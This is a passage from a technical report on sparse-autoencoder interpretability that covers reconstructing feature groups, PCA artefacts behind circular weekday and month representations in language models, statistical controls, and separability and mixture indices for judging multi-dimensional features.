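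The sum leaves out the decoder bias $b$, the constant vector that the SAE adds to every rebuilt activation, because it belongs to no particular group. Including $b$ would shift every point by the same amount, which wouldn't change the PCA plot because PCA subtracts the average. It would change the points' distances from the origin and the angles between them, though. This mattered when Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with only two sparse features on a circle centred at the origin. Sums of non-negative multiples of two vectors can only reach the wedge between them, so the SAE rebuilt the circle off-centre and used the bias to shift it back. Without the bias, the group reconstruction has the right shape but is off-centre. With ten sparse features, the learned bias was close to zero.

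The procedure almost exactly recovered the two circles in the ten-dimensional toy data. That test was easy because each data point came from only one circle, so there was nothing else to remove. The artificial benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues is harder because each point is the sum of four shapes, but decoding through the groups found from Ising couplings still reproduced all eight types of shape.

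### Projecting the raw activation

One can also ignore the strengths and use only the space that the group's decoder vectors span. Put these vectors in the columns of a matrix $U$. If none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the orthogonal projection onto their span is

$$P = U\,(U^\top U)^{-1}\,U^\top ,$$

and $Px$ is the point of the span closest to the raw activation $x$. Seven decoder vectors in a plane break the condition, because $U^\top U$ then has no inverse. In that case one uses $P = QQ^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span. A singular value decomposition of $U$ provides them.

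A three-dimensional example shows how the two methods differ. The group has decoder vectors $e_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1,0)$, each with strength 1. A sparse feature outside the group points along $(0.3, 0, 0.954)$ and has strength 2. With no bias, the activation is

$$x = (1,0,0) + (0,1,0) + 2\,(0.3,\,0,\,0.954) = (1.6,\ 1,\ 1.908).$$

The group reconstruction is $(1, 1)$ in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$. Orthogonal projection deletes the third coordinate and gives $(1.6, 1)$, where the extra 0.6 comes from the outside feature. If that feature marks the past tense, for example, each day will appear in two places, 0.6 apart.

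For a real SAE, let $e = x - \hat x$ be the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Projecting every term of the sum gives

$$Px = r_S(x) + Pb + \sum_{j \notin S} a_j(x)\,Pu_j + Pe .$$

The term $Pb$ is constant, so it does not affect PCA. The sum over outside features is the leakage. The last term contains whatever the SAE missed within the span, which is the reason to use projection. If the two methods produce different pictures, computing each term separately can show why.

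Leakage from any one unrelated feature should be small. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length inside a given $k$-dimensional subspace. For a three-dimensional subspace of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions, about 2.7% of the feature's strength leaks in, which is the square root of 3/4,096. If 64 such features are active at equal strength and their leaks point in random directions, the total is about 22% of one feature's strength. Features for related concepts can overlap with the group much more, as in the example.

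Projection also retains directions that the group hardly uses. Two decoder vectors 10° apart span a plane, but their group reconstructions stay in the 10° wedge between them. The singular values of $U$ are then 1.41 and 0.12, and the smaller one corresponds to the direction the group hardly uses. Dropping directions with very small singular values removes some of the leakage and loses little of the group.

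The group reconstruction avoids leakage only if the encoder computes the feature strengths correctly. In the example, an encoder that took the dot product of $x$ with $e_1$ would output 1.6, which includes the leakage. To output 1, it has to use a different vector, $(1, 0, -0.314)$, whose dot product with the outside feature is zero. An SAE can learn this vector because its encoder and decoder are separate. But with many more sparse features than dimensions, it cannot cancel every overlap this way, and it relies on its threshold to set the small remainders to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes features that a linear decoder can recover accurately from those that only a non-linear decoder can. Projection is linear, so it cannot completely remove the interference for the non-linear kind.

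### Using the strengths as coordinates

A third option drops the decoder vectors and treats the list of strengths $a_S(x)$ as a point, with one coordinate per sparse feature. The squared distance between two group reconstructions is

$$(a - a')^\top\, U^\top U\, (a - a') ,$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the two lists of strengths. This equals the squared distance between the lists themselves when the decoder vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Otherwise the two views can look completely different. If an SAE has shattered the idealised week into seven sparse features that fire one at a time, all seven days are equally far apart in the space of strengths, with no circle and no order. The heptagon in the group reconstruction comes entirely from where the decoder vectors point.

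A shape in the strengths is therefore interesting when it does appear. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained an SAE with 131,072 sparse features on a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They ran PCA on the strengths of 12 month-related sparse features for all 366 dates of the year, and on those of eight colour-related ones for 374 colours. Both sets reproduced shapes seen in the raw embeddings. The PCA didn't use the features' directions, so these shapes must come from how the features fire. This shows that strengths alone can be enough to reproduce a shape, but it is little evidence of how often they are, because Peng and colleagues picked the sparse features and the range of colours by exploratory inspection.

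### A comparison of four views

Bhalla and colleagues compared these options for days and colours in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 420 prompts that give a time and a day, and about 900 that ask for the colour of a hex code. For each concept, they used the same three sparse features as in their comparison of similarity measures. They plotted a PCA of the raw activations, which they treated as the ground truth. They also plotted a PCA of the activations projected onto the span of the three decoder vectors, a PCA of the group reconstructions, and the three features' strengths as coordinates. Projection onto the span recovered the continuous shape best.

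This is not a general ranking of the methods, because the set-up favors projection in several ways.

 

The ground truth and the projection are both linear views of the raw activations. The prompts follow a template, so most outside features hardly vary, and constant leakage only shifts the whole plot. Three sparse features are probably too few for a group reconstruction, since these SAEs spread each shape over many more, but the projection can pick up the contributions of omitted features that overlap with the span. Bhalla and colleagues judged the plots by eye. The comparison does show that three decoder vectors can span roughly the right space even when the three features' strengths don't trace the shape well.

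The group reconstruction is the safer way to search on ordinary text, where much besides the concept varies. Projection works well afterwards, on prompts written to vary only the concept. After finding Mistral 7B's weekday circle in group reconstructions, Engels and colleagues projected layer 8 activations from their 49 date prompts onto the plane of the circle. The projections also formed a circle, so the shape was not a product of the encoder.

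### Missing members

How an incomplete group changes the recovered shape depends on how the SAE divided that shape into features. In the idealised week with one decoder vector per day, if the group omits Wednesday's feature, Wednesday tokens activate nothing in the group and drop out, leaving a gap of 103° between Tuesday and Thursday. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday should have strength 0.555 on both features. Without the Wednesday feature, it lands in Tuesday's direction at just over half the correct distance from the centre. If the SAE has spread the week across many overlapping features, an incomplete group may distort or shrink the shape without leaving a gap.

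The check is to add neighbouring sparse features, chosen by decoder direction or by firing, and see whether the shape settles down. The score that Bhalla and colleagues used to measure capture makes this less subjective. For a group $S$ of the $n$ sparse features that best explain the concept, it is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \| m_t - r_S(x_t) \|^2}{\sum_t \| m_t - \bar m \|^2} ,$$

where $m_t$ is the concept's true contribution to activation $x_t$ and $\bar m$ is its average. A group is nearly complete when further additions barely raise $R^2$. In artificial data $m_t$ is known. In a language model, centred activations from prompts that vary little except the concept have to stand in for it, and one should centre the reconstructions as well.

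New members can also reveal more of the concept. The Mistral groups included a representation of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. They also included seasons among the months, with "winter" between December and January. An unrelated feature is more likely to appear as a separate arm of points outside the order.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

No group of features can recover what the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses the relative size of the error, $\|x - \hat x\| / \|x\|$, to bound what an analysis of sparse features can establish. The error seems smaller when reported as variance explained, the usual measure. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained explained about 85% of the variance. For centred activations, this means the error is typically $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, as long as the activation. The unexplained 15% could include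 all of a concept that accounts for 1% of the variance.

The average may also hide where the error is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that accurate reconstruction of a dominant first principal component can mask substantial error in the rest of the activation. For example, if one component has 80% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, explaining 85% of the total variance means explaining only a quarter of the remaining variance.

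When structure is missing, the group reconstruction tends to look simpler than the raw activations, with tighter clusters or fewer dimensions. Running PCA on the error vectors for the concept's tokens and colouring the points by day can reveal the missing structure. A classifier that predicts the day from the error on new prompts is a more sensitive test. The classifier should use the whole error vector, because the missing part may lie outside the group's span.

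### Cones and spokes

Activation strengths can't be negative, so all possible group reconstructions lie in a cone with its tip at the origin. The weekday groups of Engels and colleagues did look like cones, but it is unclear how much of that shape came from the language model. A ReLU unit with a negative offset subtracts a constant from every strength, so intensities that range from 0.5 to 1 can come out as 0 to 0.5. This turns a band of points well away from the origin into a cone that extends to the origin.

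When a sparse feature fires alone, it can only place points along its own decoder vector, so it reduces a continuous arc of activations to a straight line. Several of these lines look like separate clusters, even if the model's representation has no gaps. Gaps between weekdays in a group reconstruction are therefore weak evidence that the model represents days as discrete points.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) correlated the first principal component of raw activations with the vectors' lengths, then repeated PCA after scaling every vector to length 1. The same check works on a group reconstruction. Scaling removes intensity, and a real ring should remain. But scaling also turns spokes into isolated points, so it can't show whether the gaps between them are real. To test the gaps, one has to project the raw activations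 onto the same span and see whether the gaps fill in.

A second SAE of a different design is also useful. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and that these affect which concepts it can detect. Bhalla and colleagues saw this effect when they sampled points from the space around the weekdays and coloured each point by its strongest sparse feature. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs trained with a penalty on summed feature strengths divided it along flat boundaries. If a gap follows one SAE's boundaries and disappears with another, the first SAE probably caused it.

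### Selecting tokens by whether the group fires

Dropping tokens on which no feature in the group fires keeps the origin from dominating PCA, but the remaining data then depends on where the SAE's features fire. This can make a flat region with no further structure look like a curved feature. Suppose a model's activations evenly fill a disc of radius 1, and an SAE covers it with many sparse features pointing in all directions, each of which fires only when the activation extends more than 0.5 in its direction. No feature fires within 0.5 of the center, which is a quarter of the disc's area, so step 3 removes those tokens and leaves a ring.

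The remedy is to choose tokens by their text, for example every occurrence of a weekday name, and project their raw activations whether or not the group fires. If the tokens on which the group doesn't fire fill the hole, then selecting only tokens on which it fires created the hole. The share of weekday tokens on which the group doesn't fire is worth reporting either way. Selection by text misses phrases such as "the day after Monday" that refer to a day without naming it. It also misses tokens on which the group fires for an unrelated reason, and the quickest way to find those is to read a sample of the passages where the group fires most weakly.

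## Reading PCA plots without being misled

After removing everything outside each group, Engels and colleagues plotted the group's reconstructions on pairs of principal components and coloured every point by its token. The circles were usually in the second and third components, although the clearest view of the years in GPT-2 small used the third and fourth.

The first component is mostly the intensity direction, along which the circle widens into a cone. It comes first when the points spread out more along it than across the circle. A plot of components 2 and 3 shows the cone from along its axis, so intensity appears as distance from the centre. Plotting only components 1 and 2 gives a side view, in which days on opposite sides of the circle can overlap.

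### How often a shape turned up

Most groups showed no circle. Engels and colleagues plotted the 500 of their 1,000 GPT-2 groups whose decoder vectors were most similar on average, and later listed twelve as possibly interesting. The three calendar circles are on that list, but many of the other entries look more like lines. In a group of number tokens, one component tracks the number's value, and other groups separate "left" from "right", "up" from "down" or Republican from Democrat. Circles therefore make up about 0.6% of the groups inspected in GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, the days and the months were the only circles among roughly 2,000 groups, or 0.1%.

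After looking at thousands of plots, one should ask whether a few circles could be luck. Four components make six pairs, so 500 groups offer 3,000 flat views. But the calendar order is hard to get by accident. If seven days sat around a ring at random, the chance of finding them in order in at least one of six views would be at most 6/360, or 1.7%. Twelve months can go round a ring in about 20 million ways, so luck can't explain that circle. (It can still have a duller explanation than a two-dimensional feature, as the arithmetic below shows.)

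Engels and colleagues are unsure why they found so few multi-dimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some of the other groups, the clustering may have missed some features, most of these features may need more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

### What two-dimensional views miss

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, suspected a streetlight effect, because circles are flat and so easy to see, and earlier work on modular addition had primed researchers to spot them. Mendel therefore expected much more structure than anyone had found. The low yield shows that easily recognised shapes are rare among the groups this method produces. It doesn't support Mendel's expectation, but it doesn't refute it either, since people were searching by eye for shapes they already knew.

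Plotting the wrong pair of principal components can hide even a perfect circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example from a small network that represents numbers as waves of several frequencies. Components 1 and 2 both had frequency 35 and formed a circle, as did components 3 and 4, which had frequency 8. Plotting component 1 against component 3 instead produced a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that results when the horizontal and vertical coordinates oscillate at different rates.

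PCA can also miss a concept that accounts for little of the variance. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looked for the difference between short-term and long-term choices. PCA separated the two when the wording revealed the difference, but not when it was implicit, even though a linear classifier trained on the same activations was right 99.2% of the time in the implicit case. Isolating a group of features first makes PCA less likely to miss a concept, but a shapeless plot is still weak evidence that the group has no structure. Numerical tests of the point cloud at least don't depend on someone recognising a shape.

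### Why a ring of similarities gives a circle

PCA plots show a circle for any set of items whose similarity depends only on how far apart they are around a cycle. For example, suppose seven vectors of length 1 represent the days of the week, with dot products of 0.5 for neighbouring days, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. PCA plots them in a circle, even though we specified only their lengths and dot products.

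Put the dot products in a table with seven rows and seven columns. Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table a circulant matrix. Its eigenvectors are waves around the week. To see why, give day $k$ the value $\cos(2\pi mk/7)$, where $m$ is the number of full cycles in a week, and multiply by the matrix. Every day has two neighbours at each distance, one on either side, and the identity $\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b) = 2\cos a\cos b$ turns their sum back into the original wave, multiplied by

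$$\lambda_m = 1 + 2\left(0.5\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{7} + 0.2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{7} + 0.1\cos\tfrac{6\pi m}{7}\right).$$

The sine wave with the same $m$ has the same eigenvalue. Subtracting the average vector, as PCA does, removes the constant wave $m=0$ and leaves three pairs. The coordinates of day $k$ on each pair are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_m}{7}}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi mk}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi mk}{7}\right),$$

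so every pair draws a regular heptagon.

| Components | Eigenvalue of each | Share of variance for the pair | Order of days around the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.35 | 61.6% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 3 and 4 | 0.54 | 24.6% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 5 and 6 | 0.30 | 13.8% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

The usual plot shows only the first row, and it looks exactly like the idealised week from the start of this report. The plane holds about 62% of the variance here, compared with 100% in the idealised week, and the seven points span six dimensions.

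The plot also exaggerates the order of the days. Monday and Tuesday are 1.00 apart in the full space but 0.54 in the plot. Monday and Thursday are 1.34 apart in the full space and 1.21 in the plot. Thursday therefore looks more than twice as far from Monday as Tuesday does, though it is only a third farther in the full space.

A much weaker pattern can produce the same picture. Suppose neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.32 and all other pairs 0.30. With very little noise, the days still form a regular heptagon in calendar order on components 1 and 2, which now hold 35% of the variance. Seven equally similar vectors would have exactly a third of their variance in any two components. So an ordered circle means that neighbouring days are more similar than distant ones, perhaps only slightly. The share of variance measures how much of the difference between days the circle accounts for.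 That share is best computed from the averages for the seven days, because variation in intensity and other differences between tokens would otherwise lower it.

If a model also represented the times between the days, the 38% of the variance missing from the plot could belong to a closed curve that bends through six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe a rippled circle of this kind when they explain their character-count curve. Such a curve would still have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the plot doesn't show that its linear dimension is 2.

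### Circles that come from word counts

Ordinary text produces similarities of this kind. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. These models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that compares how often each pair of words occurs together with how often it would by chance. If how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry, the months' part of the matrix is circulant. They proved that the months' vectors must then be waves around the year, as in the seven-day example.

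In 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, the excess over chance falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. For a cycle with many evenly spaced items, this makes the size of the wave with $n$ cycles proportional to

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}} ,$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means a slower fall. The slowest wave is always the largest, so the first two components show a circle in calendar order. Years don't wrap around, and the same argument predicts an open curve for them, with Lissajous curves in every pair of components. Both predictions fit the word vectors, and the months and years in Gemma 2 2B also had the predicted shapes.

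Deviations from a smooth curve are also informative. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles are about those years. In the word embeddings, the vector for "May" is out of place among the months because it also represents the verb. Gemma can use context to distinguish the month from the verb, and its vector for "May" is where it should be. Gemma's vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are also unusually similar because the model processes years one digit at a time.

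Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others, which is enough for embeddings to place the months in a circle in the right order. Karkada and colleagues replaced the data on how often months appear together with the values expected by chance, and embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still produced the circle. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to produce it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The proofs apply only to word embeddings. The same shapes appear in Gemma, which suggests a common cause, but language models adjust their representations to context in ways the theory doesn't cover.

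The circle still reflects real similarities in the model, which PCA didn't create. The model places January nearer to February than to June, and later layers could use that arrangement however it arose. But the circle's origin does change what it is evidence for. A word embedding model also has the circle and does no date arithmetic, so the circle alone is poor evidence that a model calculates with dates. It also doesn't rule out twelve separate features. The case for a single two-dimensional feature needs further evidence, such as a plane that holds nearly all the variance between months, or an intervention in that plane that changes the model's answers.

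### Smooth curves from noise

PCA can also produce a neat curve from data with no underlying concept. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies random walks, $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$, where each position is the previous one plus random noise $\xi_t$. Each position therefore depends on the earlier ones, but the walk isn't heading toward any particular point.

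In a space with many more dimensions than there are steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another and have nearly the same length. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them. That is the seven-day situation again, with distance depending only on separation, except that the sequence has two ends. PCA again returns waves. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the position on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, and the component's share of the variance is

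$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2} .$$

In PCA of a high-dimensional random walk, the first component holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and their result closely matched the formula. Plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a parabola, because $\cos 2u = 2\cos^2u - 1$. The walk seems to move steadily from one side of the plot to the other while a second quantity falls and then recovers, but no event in the walk corresponds to the turning point.

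A random walk that has to return to its starting point appears as a circle in a PCA plot. Each component must complete a whole number of waves around the loop, so the components come in sine and cosine pairs, and the first pair explains the same 61% of the variance. A circle can therefore be an artefact even when two components explain a high share of the variance.

The weekday plots are not random walks in time, since their tokens come from unrelated passages. The risk of being misled is greater when researchers follow activations through successive layers, where each layer adds to what came before, or through successive training checkpoints. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein followed the weights of an image model during training, the plots strongly resembled those of a random walk. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) plots training with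 PCA but sensibly warns that turning points may be artefacts, and treats the trend as meaningful only because it also appears in the model's loss on unfamiliar data.

PCA can produce waves from signals that are only smooth or slightly shifted in time. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Maxwell Shinn's work on these "phantom oscillations" in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. They also show three very different clouds of points, one of them the outline of a dinosaur, that have the same principal components.

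Each component of a phantom oscillation has its own frequency, and lower frequencies have more variance, so they appear in earlier components. A fast oscillation in an early component therefore needs another explanation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) applies this reasoning to a network trained on nuclear physics. The first two components of the network's vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones. Alternating at every step is the fastest possible oscillation, so smoothness alone would have put it in the last component.

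A smooth curve in a PCA plot can still be informative. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* defends the horseshoe shapes found in plots of gene activity in developing cells. In its simulations, a horseshoe appeared when similarity faded gradually along an ordering and disappeared when the data consisted of separate blocks, so the shape gave correct information about the order. Even the parabola of a random walk puts the steps in the right sequence, but it is a mistake to infer a cause from its bends.

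### Controls

A control repeats the analysis on data that keep some properties of the original and lose others. The choice of control greatly affects how strong a result looks. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared six-dimensional subspaces across model families and found an overlap of 0.698. Shuffling the words reduced the overlap to 0.025. A stricter control, which kept the size of each word's displacement and randomised only its direction, gave 0.636, so only about 9% of the original overlap was left to explain.

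PCA doesn't use the labels, so shuffling the day names among the points changes the colours but not the shape. This control tests whether the order of the points around the circle matches the calendar, not whether they form one. If the analysis starts from an average for each day name, one should shuffle the labels of individual tokens before averaging, which tests whether the days differ at all.

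The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that with 20 shuffles the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048. Seven days on a ring have only 360 distinct orders, so one can compare the observed order with all of them. *Learning to Read Out* shuffles only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, so that these properties can't produce the result by themselves.

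A cluster of sparse features should be compared with random groups that have the same number of features, similar firing rates and similar angles between decoder vectors. The random groups should go through the whole procedure, including the choice of the best-looking pair of components. If the weekdays also appear in order for the random groups on the same tokens, the circle is real, but the plot isn't evidence that the clustering helped find it. This is quite possible, because a flat circle projected onto almost any plane is an ellipse.

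Another control builds groups from an SAE that never properly learned its dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values and found that they matched fully trained ones on all the standard metrics, so good reconstruction scores don't show that a dictionary's directions are meaningful. Random directions can also serve as a control for claims about a plane rather than a group. When *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) replaced a small Gemma model's PCA directions with random ones, the regular pattern in the model's loss became much flatter.

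One control draws points from a Gaussian distribution that matches the real data's covariance. The principal components and the share of variance each explains are then the same by construction, so this control can't test them. It can test whether a ring in the plot is hollow. If the real points form a circular ring, about 22% of the Gaussian points fall within half the ring's radius, where there are no real points.

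*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) shows how much of the separation between word categories covariance alone can explain. Earlier measurements, including some from the same researchers, had found that word categories were hundreds of times better separated than random partitions. Gaussian clouds with the same covariance as the real data, but no linguistic content, came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the real figure. Because the categories themselves help create that covariance, the remaining difference is a lower bound on the learned structure. The paper's comparison with untrained models, which had about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones, is easier to interpret.

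A stronger test for word embeddings is to retrain them on shuffled text, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys the pattern of which words occur together. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) did this and found that the shuffled models were at least as tree-like as the originals on one measure, so word frequency and vector length were enough to produce that shape. If Karkada and colleagues are right that co-occurrence causes the circle of months, shuffling should remove it.

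If a circle appears in components 2 and 3 because the first component tracks intensity, normalising every activation vector to length 1 should move the circle to components 1 and 2. If the original first component remains, it tracks something else, such as position in the sentence.

PCA picks the directions along which its input data vary most, so a fair test finds the axes with one set of prompts and plots another. Engels and colleagues did a version of this in layer 30 of Mistral 7B. They used activations for the seven day names to find the plane, then projected phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" into it. The early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late phrases towards the next. Similarity between day names doesn't by itself predict where these new phrases should go, although it could have produced the original heptagon of day names.

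A published plot should come with the variance of every component, the number of groups and planes the researchers inspected, and the rule they used to choose the one shown. Engels and colleagues chose the clearest planes for their main figure but also plotted the first four components of each GPT-2 circle, so readers can see what the circle looks like from the side. The list of variances matters most when the plot looks clean, because a plane that shows a perfect heptagon can account for anything from a third of the variance between days to all of it.

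## Measuring whether a group is one feature, and whether it is curved

A PCA plot can show that the days of the week form a ring, but researchers still have to judge whether the ring is one feature or several, and whether the points trace a curve or only share a plane. Engels and colleagues defined two indices for the first judgement, but neither measures curvature. Other tests do, but each misses some cases.

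### When a feature splits into parts

Engels and colleagues call a feature $f$ reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split its coordinates into two parts, $Rf + c = (a, b)$, that satisfy at least one of two conditions. Both conditions concern the distribution of $a$ and $b$ over the inputs on which the feature is active. The feature is separable if the parts are independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) .$$

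It is a mixture if, for some $w$ between 0 and 1,

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b) ,$$

where $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$ and the two terms never overlap. In a mixture, part $b$ is switched off on a fraction $w$ of the inputs. Latitude and longitude are the paper's example of a separable feature. Its example of a mixture is a representation of dog breeds that gives each breed its own direction.

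Real activations hardly ever meet either condition exactly, so the two indices measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations,

$$S(f) = \min_R\, I(a;b) ,$$

where mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one part reveals about the other. The ε-mixture index is

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big( |v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{E\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]} \Big) .$$

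In two dimensions, $v \cdot f + c = 0$ is a straight line. The index $M$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any such line. The band's half-width is $\varepsilon$ times the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M$.

For the separability index, Engels and colleagues centre the points, scale them to a root-mean-square length of $\sqrt 2$ and clip them to a 6 by 6 square. They then try 1,000 rotation angles. At each angle they count the points in a 40 by 40 grid. If $q_{ij}$ is the share of points in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $r_i$ and $s_j$ are the shares in that whole row and column, the estimate in bits is

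$$\sum_{i,j} q_{ij} \log_2 \frac{q_{ij}}{r_i\, s_j} .$$

To compute the mixture index, they set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and use gradient descent to find the best band. Counting the points inside a band gives no gradient, so they replace the band's sharp edges with a smooth sigmoid and make it steeper over 10,000 steps.

Both procedures can err in favour of irreducibility. Gradient descent may stop at a band that isn't the best one, which makes $M$ too low. Mutual information estimated on a grid of 1,600 cells also tends to be above zero for independent data, because chance makes the counts uneven. The standard estimate of this bias is up to 0.11 bits for 10,000 points, and it grows as the number of points falls. A group that rarely fires could score well for that reason alone.

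### Four ideal shapes

It is easier to see what the indices respond to on shapes for which we can work them out by hand.

The coordinates of a Gaussian cloud along its principal axes are independent, so $S = 0$. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in the chosen direction, a band extending 0.1 on either side of the centre contains 8.0% of the points. Moving the band out by $m$ multiplies its width by $\sqrt{1+m^2}$ and the density by $e^{-m^2/2}$. The product of these two factors is never above 1, so $M$ is 0.08.

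**A filled disc.** If points fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, their joint entropy is $\log_2 \pi$ bits. Each coordinate has density $\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{1-x^2}$, whose entropy is $\log_2 \pi - \frac12 \log_2 e$. The mutual information is the sum of the two coordinates' entropies minus the joint entropy,

$$I = 2\left(\log_2 \pi - \tfrac12 \log_2 e\right) - \log_2 \pi = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{e} \approx 0.21 ,$$

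and it is the same at every angle. The coordinates aren't independent because a point far to the right can't also be far up. Each coordinate has variance 1/4, so a band centred at distance $m$ from the middle holds a share of about

$$0.2\,\sqrt{\tfrac14 + m^2}\;\cdot\;\tfrac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{1-m^2} .$$

This fraction is largest at $m^2 = 3/8$, where it equals $0.25/\pi$, or about 0.08. The best band is therefore well off-centre, and a band through the middle contains only 0.064 of the points.

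On a thin circle, one coordinate fixes the other up to its sign, so the mutual information grows without limit as the grid gets finer. With the 40 by 40 grid, it is about 2.5 bits. The band that holds the most points is at the circle's edge, where the projected points are densest and the band is also wider. For radius 1, this band runs from $x = 0.77$ to $x = 1$ and covers 79° of the circle, so $M$ is 0.22. A band through the centre would hold only 0.045 of the points.

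Suppose the points form a cross, with half spread evenly along a horizontal line from −1 to 1 and the other half along a vertical one. Two one-dimensional features that never fire together produce this shape. A band along one line holds all of that line's points and a few of the other's, so $M$ is 0.52. $S$ is 1 bit, because either coordinate reveals only which line the point is on. On the separability index alone, a cross looks more like a single feature than a disc does, so one needs both indices.

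The value of $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, but computing $M$ at two values is a useful check, because halving $\varepsilon$ halves $M$ for a smooth cloud and barely changes it for a true mixture.

| Shape | $S$ (bits) | $M$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $M$ at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Filled disc | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Thin circle | about 2.5 on the grid | 0.22 | 0.16 |
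| Cross | 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

There is no agreed threshold for the share of points in the band that indicates a mixture. In their artificial examples, Engels and colleagues judged a mixture unlikely at 17.8% and likely at 25.9%. A perfect circle falls between these values.

A filled disc is flat, but it is also irreducible, because no rotation makes its coordinates independent and no line through it contains a fixed share of the points. Only its outline makes it irreducible, since a filled square has a separability index of zero. The indices can therefore help distinguish one feature from several, but they can't distinguish a flat region from a curved manifold. A high $S$ suggests that the points leave much of the plane empty, which is true of crossed straight lines as well as curves.

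A circular feature fills a disc when its intensity varies. A disc-shaped cloud of activations could therefore come from a circle of weekdays at many intensities, or from a plane in which each position represents a different state. Scaling every vector to length 1 doesn't distinguish the two, because it turns both into a ring.

### Scores for the GPT-2 groups

Engels and colleagues computed both indices for all 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small. They calculated each index on the planes of principal components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, averaged it over the planes, and ranked the groups by $(1 - M)\,S$. The days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They also sorted the groups on each index separately and gave each group the better of its two positions. The days then came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th, so they were outside the top 50 on both indices.

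The ranking puts the three known circles near the top without anyone looking at a plot, but it would have been a poor way to discover them, because eight groups that are not known circles rank above the days group. In two of the high-scoring groups, one for "such" and one for "B", the points cluster partly by which token comes next. The averaging may also lower circles' scores, because a perfect circle in components 2 and 3 contributes a quarter of its group's score.

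Computing the index $M$ only in planes can make a group of separate features look much like one feature. Suppose the days of the week form seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon. A line through two corners holds 2/7 of the points, so $M$ is 0.29 however small $\varepsilon$ is. Strictly applied, the definition therefore makes any finite set of isolated points a mixture. Now suppose the seven days span six dimensions but still form a heptagon in the first two components, like the days with slightly similar neighbours in the discussion of PCA. A flat five-dimensional slice passes through any six of the seven points, so $M$ rises from 0.29 in the plane to 6/7, or 0.86, in the full space, where the group looks like a set of separate features. For a group of isolated clusters, it makes sense to compute the index over all the dimensions with appreciable variance together.

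### Comparing two kinds of dimension

A shape that doesn't fill its subspace has a lower intrinsic dimension than linear dimension. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and linear dimension 2, while a disc has 2 for both. PCA gives the linear dimension, usually as the number of components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance.

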